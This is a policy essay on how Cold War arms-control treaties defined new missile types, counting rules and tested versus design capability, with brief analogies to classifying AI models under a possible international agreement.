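The rule left many other improvements unrestricted. If the original missile's size stayed almost constant, a state could make it more accurate with better guidance, or harder to destroy by mounting it on a truck, without making it a new type under this test.

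The fixed date mattered as much as the 5 per cent limit. Suppose the owner raises a missile's throw-weight by 4 per cent at a time. If the owner compares each version only with the one before, every step stays within the limit, but eleven steps add 54 per cent. If the owner must compare every version with the missile of 1979, the second step breaks the rule because it brings the total increase to 8.2 per cent. Negotiators would face the same choice of baseline for AI models that developers keep modifying.

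The one permitted new type had not flown in 1979, so the negotiators gave it its own baseline. Its first launch fixed the number of stages and the propellants. The designers could adjust the other measurements until the twenty-fifth launch, or the last launch before deployment if that came sooner. During the last twelve of those launches, no measurement could vary by more than 10 per cent from one flight to another, which made it hard to test two quite different missiles under one name. After those launches, the 5 per cent limit applied.

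### The SS-25 and its supposed ancestor

In October 1982 the Soviets began testing a ten-warhead missile, the SS-24, and told Washington that this was their one new type. In February 1983 they tested the SS-25, a smaller missile with a single warhead, designed to be launched from a truck. When the Americans asked about it, Moscow replied that it was a modernised version of the SS-13, a missile from the late 1960s.

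The rule let a state claim that a missile was a modified version of any of its earlier missiles. Both the SS-13 and the SS-25 had three solid-fuel stages. A U.S. State Department note also lists the SS-16 and SS-20 among earlier Soviet solid-fuel missiles of similar size. Moscow could not have used either, because SALT II specifically banned the SS-16 and the SS-20 was an intermediate-range missile. In March 1984 the Federation of American Scientists judged that the Soviets had probably thought of the SS-13 during the drafting of the treaty and had planned to use it as a loophole.

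Some American officials at first suggested that the SS-25 might be a permitted modification, according to a 1983 press report in the CIA's files. In January 1984, Washington charged a probable violation. The White House directive *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (February 1985) called the missile a prohibited second new type. A December 1985 directive of the same title added that deploying it was a further violation. Because the treaty was unratified, both directives described the breach as a violation of a political commitment.

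The American case rested mainly on throw-weight. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that the SS-25 had 50 per cent more throw-weight than the SS-13, ten times the permitted difference. The Soviet Union replied that the Americans had no reliable figure for the SS-13 because it had been tested when surveillance was poorer. In June 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, said that the United States had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight and overestimated the SS-25's.

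The Soviet claim could be true only if the American estimates contained large but possible errors. The SS-25's throw-weight could be at most 1.05 times the SS-13's, and the Americans put it at 1.5 times. If the SS-13's true figure was 20 per cent above the American estimate and the SS-25's was 16 per cent below it, the ratio falls to 1.05. The US Air Force had overstated the Backfire's range by more than either of these errors. But here the Americans would have had to make two substantial errors that both happened to raise the ratio, underestimating the SS-13 and overestimating the SS-25.

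The Soviets could have supported their claim by disclosing the weights of both missiles, but they refused. They also encrypted much of the data that the SS-25 radioed to the ground during its tests. A missile typically sends such data on 40 to 60 channels. The Soviets had encoded some of them since the mid-1970s, but officials said the encryption was heaviest on the SS-25. SALT II banned only encryption that impeded verification, and American negotiators admitted that deciding when it did so required judgement. American surveillance ships near the impact area were also reportedly out of action during at least one test.

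Earle thought the Soviets had increased their encryption when Washington made clear it would not ratify the treaty. The encryption hid information the United States needed to apply the 5 per cent rule. President Reagan made a similar complaint about Soviet efforts to hide which launcher went with which missile during tests. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires* quotes him as warning that this could make future missiles harder to measure too.

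Washington had a second argument in case the SS-25 really was a modernised SS-13. SALT II barred both sides from testing an existing type of single-warhead missile with a warhead weighing less than half the throw-weight, to stop them leaving room for warheads they could add later. The Americans put the SS-25's warhead at 40 to 50 per cent of its throw-weight. If that estimate was right, the Soviets had broken one of the two rules, whether the missile was a new type or an existing one.

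Moscow denied this too, and the second argument depended on the same disputed estimate of throw-weight as the first. If the SS-25's throw-weight was 16 per cent lower than the Americans thought, the warhead made up 50 per cent of it rather than 42 per cent, and the treaty allowed that. The Federation of American Scientists added that even a share of 40 per cent left room for at most one extra warhead. In 1984 the Federation considered the evidence too weak for a charge of probable violation.

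The later American findings drew on up to two more years of tests, and the estimated difference is large enough that they are more likely to be right than wrong. Washington maintained the charge after the Cold War. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* lists the SS-25 among the most clear-cut violations in a presidential report of March 1993. Hafemeister, who had worked on arms control treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, thought the presidential report was poor scholarship, but his detailed criticism concerned a different treaty.

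The two governments never settled the matter. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the SS-25's deployment an "unquestionable violation" of Soviet assurances (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*). Soviet foreign ministry spokesman Vladimir Lomeiko replied that no deployment had breached the treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact*). By June 1986 Weinberger counted 72 of the missiles in service. Reagan cited the SS-25 and the encryption when he abandoned the SALT limits.

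The United States was by then developing a second new missile of its own, the single-warhead Midgetman. Officials said this did not violate the treaty because the missile was far from its first flight test. They were right under the treaty's wording, which banned flight-testing and deploying such a missile but not designing one.

### When it pays to call a missile new

The definition of a new type came up again in the START I talks. General Edward Rowny, who had worked on the heavy bomber definition in the 1970s, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the Soviets refused to take throw-weight into account, though he considered it the best measure of a weapon's potential. If the definition ignored throw-weight, a state could raise a missile's payload considerably and still present the missile as the old type, as long as its other measurements stayed within their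 limits.

START I also changed what a state could gain from the classification. Under SALT II, a state that had used the one new type it was allowed had a strong incentive to describe its next missile as an old one. The START I text published by Equipo Nizkor provides for new types but counts their warheads differently. Each missile of an existing type counted as carrying the number of warheads listed in an agreed database, while each missile of a new type generally counted as carrying the largest number that type had carried in flight tests.

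This could make it worthwhile to claim that a missile was new. Suppose the data base lists a missile with ten warheads and its owner now wants to deploy it with three. As an existing type, each missile still counts as ten warheads toward the limit. If the owner modifies the missile enough to call it new and tests it with three warheads, each one might count as only three. The owner could then deploy more missiles and might still be able to put extra warheads on them later. A state could also gain when the data base lists a missile with one warhead, because a modified version declared new can enter the count with several.

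The START negotiators limited the first kind of gain by setting a minimum warhead count for new types that reused an existing multiple-warhead front section or had a single warhead. The minimum was 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, rounded down. For a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms and a warhead of 300 kilograms, the result is 5.3, so the missile counts as carrying at least five warheads. An owner who reused the old front section and tested the missile with only three would still have to count five.

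## Counting rules and visible differences

Satellite photographs of a missile silo don't show how many warheads the missile inside carries, and photographs of a bomber don't show what is in its closed bomb bay. Several SALT II ceilings depended on these facts, because a missile with MIRVs counted toward limits that did not apply to a missile with one warhead. The negotiators therefore adopted counting rules, which put every weapon of a given type in the same class regardless of what each one carried. They made exceptions mainly for weapons that looked different from the outside.

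### How a missile came to count as MIRVed

American officials first hoped to identify MIRVed missiles by their silos. According to Huisken's *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (1980), they had concluded before the Vladivostok summit that the Soviets could not install any of their new ICBMs without visibly altering the existing silos. If every new missile had carried MIRVs, an altered silo would have meant a MIRVed missile. But the Soviets began by deploying a single-warhead version of the SS-18, their largest new missile, so an altered silo no longer showed that the missile inside had MIRVs.

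The Americans wanted to count all such silos anyway. In the mid-1970s, Iklé told Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* that the Soviets in Geneva would now count every launcher for the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 against the Vladivostok limit of 1,320, except at two missile fields. Soviet leaders had already accepted that any missile tested with MIRVs should count as MIRVed, but their negotiators had not agreed until then to apply the same reasoning to launchers.

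The finished rule in SALT II has three steps:

1. If a state has flight-tested a type of missile with two or more warheads that can go to separate targets, every missile of that type counts as MIRVed. It makes no difference that the state has also tested the type with one warhead.
2. Any launcher that contains or launches such a missile counts as a MIRV launcher.
3. Every other launcher of the same type then counts too, apart from those used only for tests and training.

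The SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 had each flown both with one warhead and with several, so a single-warhead SS-18 counted toward the limits of 1,320, 1,200 and 820 just as a ten-warhead SS-18 did. The rule therefore gave the Soviets a reason to fill their silos with the ten-warhead version.

The negotiators also tried to prevent new technology from creating loopholes. They described the computers and small rockets that existing missiles used to send warheads to separate targets, then added any other devices that engineers might develop for the purpose. A silo being converted counted as soon as the work definitely showed its purpose, and a converted submarine counted when it next went to sea.

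The rule applied only to missiles that had been tested with MIRVs. In September 1977 Carter pointed out to Gromyko that a state could test a new missile with one warhead and then fit it with a MIRV system already proved on another missile. Gromyko had understood that American sensors could tell a single-warhead test from a MIRV test. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he asked, "Since when was the U.S. a technically underdeveloped country?" But better sensors would not have solved the problem Carter raised, because the test he described would have involved only one warhead.

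SALT II closed part of this gap by barring both sides from deploying an existing type of ICBM with more warheads than that type had carried in tests by May 1, 1979.

### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The two fields the Soviets wanted to treat separately were Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Soviet Ukraine. American intelligence analysts counted 120 launchers there in October 1972, according to an estimate republished by The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents. The launchers held SS-11s, older missiles without MIRVs. The analysts thought the missiles might be intended for targets in Europe, though they could also reach the United States.

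MIRVed missiles later stood in the same fields as the single-warhead missiles, in similar launchers. The general rule could not settle how many of these launchers counted. All of them counted if they were one type, but only the MIRVed ones did if they were two, and the governments disagreed about whether a satellite could see the difference.

Carter asked the Soviets to count every launcher in both fields. Gromyko called the problem "artificially contrived" and said that MIRV launchers had distinctive visible features that American satellites could pick out. But he agreed to count all the launchers in both fields within the limit of 820 MIRVed ICBM launchers, and told Carter that the decision had been painful. He said Moscow had taken into account Carter's assurance that the Soviets could put MIRVs on as many of their heavy missiles as they liked within that limit.

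Gromyko may have been right about the satellites. The Americans stood to gain if more Soviet silos counted, so they had a reason to exaggerate their uncertainty, and they could not easily prove the uncertainty was real without revealing how much their satellites could see. The Soviets had a reason to understate it. Counting whole fields meant that neither government had to settle the question.

The treaty counts all ICBM launchers in the two areas as MIRVed and gives no reason. This made the count easy to check, but launchers that may have held only single-warhead missiles also used up places under the Soviet limit of 820. The Soviets still had room for them. In a declaration published by the Federation of American Scientists (1979), they reported 608 MIRVed ICBM launchers on the day of signing, which left 212 places free.

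The negotiators did not want to repeat the argument at other bases, so they agreed that any MIRV launchers built or substantially altered after the treaty took effect would have to look different from other launchers. Construction programmes already under way when the treaty was signed were exempt.

### Showing what an aircraft cannot do

Bombers raised a similar problem, because air forces and navies use the same basic aircraft for several jobs. SALT II counted every aircraft of a heavy bomber type, so without an exemption, a tanker that shared a bomber's airframe would have counted even if it carried only fuel.

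The Fourth Agreed Statement, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty, exempts an aircraft with "functionally related observable differences" that indicate it cannot perform a heavy bomber's mission. The other side must be able to verify the difference with its own satellites and sensors, though the owner may cooperate to make this easier. The difference must also affect whether the aircraft can perform the mission. If engineers removed a tanker's bomb bay doors and filled the bay with fixed fuel tanks, a photograph could show that the aircraft could not drop bombs. A red stripe on the tail would be just as visible but would not qualify, because the crew could still load a bomb.

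The clearest application was to the Soviet Union's 31 Bison tankers, built as versions of a bomber on the treaty's list. The Soviets promised to give them functionally related differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force, but the treaty never entered into force, so the deadline never applied.

Negotiators treated the Tu-142, a naval version of the Bear bomber that hunted submarines, more leniently. They declared that in its current configuration it was a different type from the Bear, and specifically excused it from the test of functional differences. The Soviets could go on improving it for anti-submarine work. An exemption based on an aircraft's current role works only if the other side can tell when that role changes. The parties added that the exemption set no precedent, which suggests that they knew how far it departed from their general rule.

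Every American B-52 counted towards the overall total, but only those equipped for long-range cruise missiles also counted towards the 1,320 limit on MIRVed missiles and cruise missile bombers. Under the treaty, any "externally observable differences" were enough to distinguish the two groups. An extra panel where the wing meets the body would have qualified, even if it had no effect on what the aircraft could carry.

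The Americans needed this concession. On the day of signing they declared 573 heavy bombers, of which only three were equipped for long-range cruise missiles. They also had 1,046 launchers for MIRVed missiles, 550 for ICBMs and 496 on submarines. The three bombers brought the total to 1,049, well within the limit. If the other bombers had been indistinguishable from those three, nearly all of them could have counted too, bringing the total to around 1,600.

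A mark of this kind depends more on trust than a change that removes a capability. Ground crews might load cruise missiles onto an unmarked B-52, and nothing would reveal it until somebody photographed the missiles. Rebuilding a tanker as a bomber takes longer, which gives the other side more time to notice. But requiring the Americans to disable most of their B-52s would have defeated the purpose of letting them keep bombers. The weaker test also risked less because an unmarked B-52 still counted towards the overall total.

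### The 600-kilometre line

A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead. Under SALT II, even a short-range aircraft could count as a heavy bomber if it carried air-launched cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres.

The 600-kilometre figure came out of a bargaining dispute. In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that under the Vladivostok accord each airborne missile with a range above 600 kilometres would count towards the total, but he did not specify which kind of missile. The Soviets said he meant both ballistic and cruise missiles, and the Americans said he meant only ballistic ones. Huisken sides with the Soviets, partly because the United States was developing a long-range cruise missile for its bombers but was not considering a ballistic one. In September 1975 the Americans proposed raising the threshold for cruise missiles to between about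 1,500 and 2,000 kilometres, but the Soviets refused.

Both sides also had to agree on what "range" meant. A cruise missile can follow a winding route around mountains and air defences, so it may fly much farther than the straight-line distance to its target. SALT II defined range as the distance a missile could cover in its "standard design mode" before running out of fuel, measured along its path over the ground. A missile that can fly 700 kilometres therefore exceeds the treaty's 600-kilometre threshold, even if military planners use it only against targets 550 kilometres away.

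The difference mattered a good deal to the Americans. When the two sides were discussing a maximum range of 2,500 kilometres for air-launched cruise missiles, Washington argued that the limit should apply to the distance to the target rather than the total distance flown. The Pentagon reportedly wanted missiles that could fly 3,750 kilometres in all, to leave fuel for detours. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought 3,250 would be enough.

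Even with an agreed measure, neither side could be sure of the range of the other's missiles. In an introductory note to Huisken's monograph, the series editor Robert O'Neill wrote that observers could not reliably work out a cruise missile's range by inspecting it from outside, watching its test flights or noting what carried it. If a missile lands after 590 kilometres, observers may not know whether it had enough fuel to fly further. The treaty automatically counted any missile that had flown more than 600 kilometres in a test, along with every missile of the same type unless it was visibly different. The parties had to estimate the range of a missile that had never flown that far. They also left "standard design mode" undefined, although speed and altitude affect how long the fuel lasts.

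Huisken lists the AS-3, an air-launched missile the Soviets had in 1974, among those with a range above 600 kilometres. Yet in June 1979 the Soviet Union declared that none of its heavy bombers were equipped for cruise missiles of that range. It may have withdrawn the missile or measured its range differently. The declaration gave only the number of bombers, so it does not explain the discrepancy.

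In February 1979 American officials disclosed that the Soviets had been testing another air-launched cruise missile at a range of about 1,200 kilometres. They launched it from the Backfire. The missile clearly exceeded the treaty's range threshold, but that did not necessarily make the Backfire a heavy bomber. The article defining heavy bombers covered types "equipped" for such missiles but did not specify when a test installation became equipment.

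The largest gap concerned missiles launched from land and sea. The negotiators covered these in a temporary protocol. According to Huisken, the terms that emerged in September 1977 banned deploying versions with a range above 600 kilometres but allowed testing them. Carter told Gromyko that the United States had launched the same missile from the ground, the sea and the air, but would test long-range versions only from aircraft in future. This did not reassure Gromyko, who said that once a missile had flown from an aircraft, a factory could mass-produce it for launch from the ground or ships.

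The two sides also disagreed about how to count aircraft that could carry many missiles. The Americans wanted the option of putting cruise missiles on wide-bodied transports, and the Soviets argued that an aircraft with 60 missiles should count three times if a B-52 with 20 counted once. SALT II counted each aircraft once but limited the missiles. No existing type of heavy bomber was allowed to carry more than 20 long-range cruise missiles, and the average across all bombers equipped for them could not exceed 28. A country with 100 B-52s carrying 20 each could therefore add 50 purpose-built carriers with 44 each, which would bring the average to 28.

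### Overcounting and undercounting

SALT II counted launchers and bombers rather than warheads, so two forces with the same count could differ greatly in what they could destroy. The Soviets had tested the SS-17 with up to four warheads, the SS-19 with six and the SS-18 with ten. If they had used all 820 launchers allowed for MIRVed ICBMs for SS-17s, they would have had 3,280 warheads. With 308 SS-18s, the limit for heavy missiles, and 512 SS-19s, they would have had 6,152.

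Counting warheads by the tested maximum creates the opposite error, an overcount. The Americans had tested the Minuteman III with seven warheads but deployed it with no more than three. At seven each, their 550 missiles would have counted as 3,850 warheads, more than twice the deployed maximum of 1,650. SALT II did not count warheads this way, though the Americans promised to deploy no more than three on each missile.

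When START I made warheads one of the main things it counted, negotiators deliberately undercounted those on some bombers. According to a Reagan Library document from the talks, each bomber equipped only for gravity bombs would count as one delivery vehicle under a limit of 1,600 and as one warhead under a limit of 6,000, even if it could carry several bombs. A bomber takes hours to reach its target, so it is less suited than a missile to a surprise attack. Undercounting bombers' weapons gives both sides a reason to prefer bombers to missiles.

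New START, the US-Russian treaty that took effect in 2011 and expired in February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Each deployed missile counted as the number of warheads actually on it, which inspectors could check on site. Each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Bombers did not normally carry nuclear weapons in peacetime, so counting only what was on board would usually have given zero.

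The table applies the New START rule to three hypothetical groups of weapons. The loaded bombers carry 20 cruise missiles each, the most that SALT II allowed on a B-52.

| | Warheads on board | Warheads counted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles with 3 warheads each | 300 | 300 |
| 60 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each | 1,200 | 60 |
| 60 empty bombers | 0 | 60 |

Suppose a country has reached the limit of 1,550 warheads. If it takes 60 warheads off its missiles, it can add 60 bombers, which could carry 1,200 warheads in a war. Its official total stays the same, but the number it could use rises by 1,140. The country would still have to build the bombers and fit them under a separate limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, so it could not repeat the exchange indefinitely.

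## Tested capability and inherent capability

Negotiators can classify a weapon by its tested capability, which is what the other side has seen it do, or by its inherent capability, which is what its design would allow. Under SALT II, a missile counted as MIRVed once its type had flown with several warheads. No flight test settled how to classify the Backfire bomber, so American analysts estimated its range from its size and shape.

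If a treaty classifies a weapon by its tested capability, the owner has a reason to avoid a test that would put it in a restricted class, or to stage one that puts it in a permitted class. A developer could do the same if an AI model's classification depended on capability tests. If the treaty instead classifies a weapon by what its design makes possible, skipping a test helps the owner less, but the other side usually has only an estimate of that capability, which the owner can dispute.

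### Testing "in an ABM mode"

The 1972 ABM Treaty used both approaches. Article VI barred each side from giving air-defence missiles and other non-ABM equipment the capability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, and from testing that equipment "in an ABM mode". The treaty text in the National Academies' *SALT I ABM Treaty* defines an ABM interceptor as a missile built and deployed for an ABM role "or of a type tested in an ABM mode".

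The treaty did not define the phrase. In April 1972 the United States announced its own interpretation. An interceptor test would count if the target followed the path of a strategic missile, if the interceptor flew higher than air defence required, or if the test was conducted together with an ABM test at the same test range. A radar would count if it measured such a target during re-entry, but not if it was used for range safety or instrumentation.

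In 1973 and 1974 the Americans saw signs that the radar of the Soviet SA-5 air-defence missile was tracking strategic missiles in flight. According to the State Department account printed by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Soviets might have been using the radar as a precise measuring instrument, or they might have begun adapting the SA-5 for missile defence. Adapting it would have required much more testing, of a different kind, and visible changes to the rest of the system, which American intelligence had not seen.

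The Soviets replied that they had tested no air-defence radar in an ABM mode, and that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for range safety or instrumentation. The Americans had exempted the same uses in their own statement. The tracking stopped soon after the Americans complained, and they never learned for certain what it had been for.

In November 1978 the two governments agreed on a definition in the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI*. A radar counted if it tracked a strategic missile and guided an ABM interceptor towards it, or tracked the missile in conjunction with an ABM radar that was guiding an interceptor. It did not count if a missile merely crossed its field of view during normal operation.

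This definition alone would not have ruled out the Soviet explanation for the SA-5. The parties therefore also agreed not to use air-defence radars as instruments for measuring strategic missiles at test ranges, and not to test air-defence and ABM equipment at the same range at the same time. These rules were easier to check because nobody had to establish the purpose of a test.

The definition stayed secret for years, and the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) still described its terms as classified. Outsiders therefore had trouble judging accusations of cheating, such as the Heritage Foundation's claim in *Soviet SALT Cheating* that the Soviets had repeatedly tested air-defence missiles in an ABM mode at altitudes above 100,000 feet.

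That altitude, about 30 kilometres, is weak evidence by itself. Under the Pentagon's own rule of thumb, a test needed a closer look only if the intercept took place above 40 kilometres or the target flew faster than 2 kilometres per second, and even then it was not automatically a violation.

### Theatre defences and the 1997 agreements

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired dozens of short-range Scud missiles at Israel and at allied forces in Saudi Arabia, and American Patriot missiles had limited success against them. The United States wanted better theatre missile defences, which stop shorter-range missiles in a regional war. The ABM Treaty allowed such systems but did not clearly distinguish them from strategic defences.

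The best available precedent for defining a strategic missile set the minimum range too low for the Americans. The SALT I limits had covered a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres, so any missile with a longer range might count as strategic. By the 1990s China had a land-based missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres, and an American defence against it could therefore fall under the ABM limits.

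In negotiations that began in 1993, the Clinton administration proposed that an interceptor should fall under the treaty only if tests had shown that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second. The Chinese missile reached about that speed, while modern strategic missiles reached at least 7. The administration recognised that its theatre defences might have some theoretical ability to stop strategic missiles, but it did not want the treaty to cover them unless tests demonstrated that ability.

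Russia objected that an interceptor might be able to hit a strategic missile even if nobody had ever tested it against one. It proposed to count any interceptor that could hit a target moving at 3 kilometres per second or that flew faster than that itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Army's main new interceptor reportedly flew at about 2.8 kilometres per second, just under the proposed limit. Two options for the Navy flew at between 4 and 4.8, so Russia's rule would have ruled out both.

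The final agreements combined the American figure for target speed with the Russian figures for target range and interceptor speed.

| | American proposal, 1993 | Russian reply | 1997 terms, slower interceptors | 1997 terms, faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor speed | No limit | 3 km/s | Up to 3 km/s | Above 3 km/s |
| Target speed | 5 km/s, if demonstrated | 3 km/s, demonstrated or not | Up to 5 km/s in tests | Up to 5 km/s in tests |
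| Target range | No limit | 3,500 km | Up to 3,500 km in tests | Up to 3,500 km in tests |

Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), an interceptor that stayed within all three limits during tests was "deemed" not to have the capability to counter strategic missiles. Even if Russian engineers believed it could hit one, their belief no longer affected its legal status.

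The parties also anticipated that a state could fire an interceptor slowly at a target, fire it at full speed with no target, and claim that the fast flights did not count. Under an attached understanding, a missile counted as an interceptor in all its launches if it had flown even once against a ballistic target.

Faster interceptors, which worried Russia most, remained in dispute. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) limited their test targets and banned interceptors in space, but meeting those terms did not automatically make a system compliant, and each government would judge its own systems. The parties promised not to deploy theatre defences that posed a "realistic threat" to each other's strategic forces, without defining "realistic". Some Russian observers thought that both sides had to approve a fast system before either could deploy it, but the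 Clinton administration denied that Russia had a veto.

The agreements also faced opposition in Washington. The Arms Control Association's *SCC Parties Sign Agreements On Mulitlateralization, TMD Systems* predicted a tough battle in the Senate. Some members of Congress thought the United States would hold back its own programmes to avoid arguments with Moscow. By April 2000 the administration had still not submitted the agreements to the Senate. They had not entered into force when the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, so the new dividing lines were never applied to a real dispute.

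### One long flight: the RS-26

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It measured range differently for ballistic and cruise missiles. For a new type of ballistic missile, range meant the greatest distance it had flown in tests, according to the treaty text in the Los Angeles Times (1987). For a cruise missile, it meant the distance the design allowed, as in SALT II.

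The RS-26 Rubezh, a truck-launched Russian ballistic missile, became a test case for the first rule. *RS-26 Rubezh*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists five launches. The first, in September 2011, failed after eight kilometres. In May 2012 the missile flew 5,800 kilometres with a single light warhead, 300 kilometres beyond the banned range. The next three flights, between October 2012 and 2015, covered about 2,000 kilometres each.

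The RS-26 qualified as an intercontinental missile because of its one long flight. Most ballistic missiles fly farther with a lighter payload, so a country can move a missile across a nearby range threshold by choosing what it carries. Later flights used heavier payloads, which may be closer to what Russia intended to deploy.

American critics called the short flights a violation of the INF Treaty. A Russian defence official, quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Russia Again Flight Tests New ICBM to Treaty-Violating Range*, replied that Russia had given the United States the missile's flight data and that the data proved it was intercontinental.

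The Russians had the better argument on the wording of the rule. The treaty used the greatest range flown in tests, and the RS-26 had exceeded 5,500 kilometres. Short test flights do not show that a missile cannot fly farther. The SS-11 could hit targets from 2,000 to 11,000 kilometres away, and Russia regularly tested the SS-25 over the same short route it used for the RS-26. The critics had a stronger case about the RS-26's purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) concluded that Russia probably developed it as an intermediate-range weapon and called it intercontinental because the INF Treaty was still in force.

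Labeling the RS-26 an intercontinental missile meant that each one Russia deployed would have counted toward the New START limits, leaving room for fewer missiles that could comfortably reach the United States.

Russia could perhaps still have argued that a prototype's test range did not yet count. Under New START, a new missile remained a prototype until its owner had launched more than 20 or deployed the first launcher for it, and its characteristics became fixed only when the owner declared it a new type. Russia planned to exhibit the RS-26 to American inspectors in November 2015 but cancelled the event. It apparently ended development in 2018 without deploying the missile, so the question was never settled.

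On November 21, 2024, Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a missile that President Vladimir Putin called Oreshnik. The Pentagon said it was based on the RS-26, according to The War Zone's *Russia's Experimental Ballistic Missile Used To Strike Ukraine*. According to NSRI's *Russia's November 21 Missile Attack on Dnipro*, Ukrainian military intelligence at first thought the missile "probably" belonged to another system, Kedr. CSIS's *Oreshnik* describes it as likely a modified RS-26 and gives American range estimates of 3,500 to 5,470 kilometres. Russia used the missile again in January 2026, against a target in Lviv.

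Neither strike broke the INF Treaty, which had ended in 2019. If the Pentagon is right about the missile's origin, the Oreshnik supports the suspicion that the RS-26 was always suited to intermediate ranges. It does not prove that the 2012 classification was false, because some Western analysts think Russian engineers removed a booster stage from the RS-26 to make the Oreshnik. If they did, removing that stage turned a missile that the treaty allowed into one that it would have banned.

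### Two sets of tests: the 9M729

The United States first accused Russia in 2014 of violating the INF Treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, and in late 2017 it made public the missile's Russian name, 9M729. A year later, the US director of national intelligence described how he believed Russia had hidden the missile's range.

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* describes an exception in the treaty that let a state test a long-range cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. According to Coats, Russia first flew the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, then flew the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres.

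Taken separately, the long flights could have been tests of a naval missile, and the short ones tests of a permitted ground-launched missile. Together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile that it knew could fly to a banned range. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) explains that, after the long flights, the missile would break the treaty as soon as Russia put it on a mobile launcher, even if it flew only short distances from there.

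A cruise missile's range depended on its design, so short flights from the mobile launcher could not make the 9M729 legal. But to prove a violation, the Americans had to show that the same missile had made both sets of flights. Coats noted that the 9M729 closely resembled other missiles from the same design bureau, and that Russia was testing permitted missiles at the same site. He thought Russia had counted on the permitted missiles for cover.

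American analysts apparently took six years to reach a conclusion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014), which suggested two explanations. Either the intelligence agencies had disagreed about what the missile could do, or the early flights had stayed under 500 kilometres and only a later one had gone farther.

The treaty's rule on types was meant to stop states from hiding a few illegal launchers among legal ones, but it could also have outlawed much of a legal force. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) quotes the American finding that the ban covered every missile of the type and every launcher of any type used to fire it. The arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis thought that Russia was firing the 9M729 from the same kind of launcher as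 the Iskander, a permitted short-range missile. If so, he wrote in a post quoted by The Moscow Times (2017), every Iskander launcher appeared to be a violation.

Russia denied the charge throughout. According to Coats, Russia did not admit that the missile existed until Washington published its name, and then said the missile could not reach the banned ranges. Russia gave its maximum range as 480 kilometres. Coats also said Russia had refused to answer questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher, and kept asking for details to learn how the Americans had detected them. This is the American account, and the United States did not publish the flight data that outsiders would need to check it.

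Evidence from the war in Ukraine later supported the American claim about range. Ukrainian prosecutors said a 9M729 fired on October 5, 2025 flew more than 1,200 kilometres before hitting a house near Lviv, where five people died. Lewis and analysts at the defence intelligence company Janes examined photographs of debris and thought it probably came from a 9M729, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse*.

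The reporters could not verify where or when the photographs were taken, and the distance figure comes from a government at war with Russia. Russian engineers could also have changed the missile since the treaty ended. Still, 1,200 kilometres is two and a half times the range that Russia claimed, and small improvements would not easily explain the difference. The flight is weaker evidence about Coats's account of the tests, which took place a decade or more earlier.

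A design-based range limit is hard to check when a missile's range is close to it. The US Army designed the Precision Strike Missile for a maximum range of 499 kilometres, one kilometre short of the banned range. An outside analyst would need an extremely accurate estimate to distinguish it from a missile that could fly 510 kilometres. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, the Army tested the missile beyond 499 kilometres in October 2021, two years after the treaty ended.

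## Narrow and general AI: where a line could be drawn

Generality has no agreed unit of measurement, whereas Washington and Moscow both measured missile range in kilometres in the INF dispute. Drafters and commentators have suggested separating general AI from narrow AI by intended purpose, variety of tasks, training data, training compute, measured capability or autonomy. Inspectors could apply some of these criteria before training starts, but others require a finished model, which may be too late if the model itself is dangerous.

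### Intended purpose

The simplest way to permit narrow AI is to judge a system by its purpose. Two articles of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft written at MIRI, take this approach. Article IV lets an international technical body authorise otherwise prohibited training for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director-general considers safe. Article VIII leaves research on specific applications unrestricted if it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities". Its examples include medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation.

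The European Union's AI Act also bans some systems according to how people use them. Katalina Hernandez (2025) summarises the list in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*. It includes social scoring and software that infers people's emotions at work. The emotion rule has an exception for medical and safety uses, so whether an employer can legally use a program can depend on the purpose.

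A developer can declare a system's purpose before training, and others can later compare the declaration with how people use the system. But a purpose describes the developer's plans and may reveal little about what the system can do. The Soviets could truthfully say they had built the Backfire for missions around their own periphery, even though it could reach the United States.

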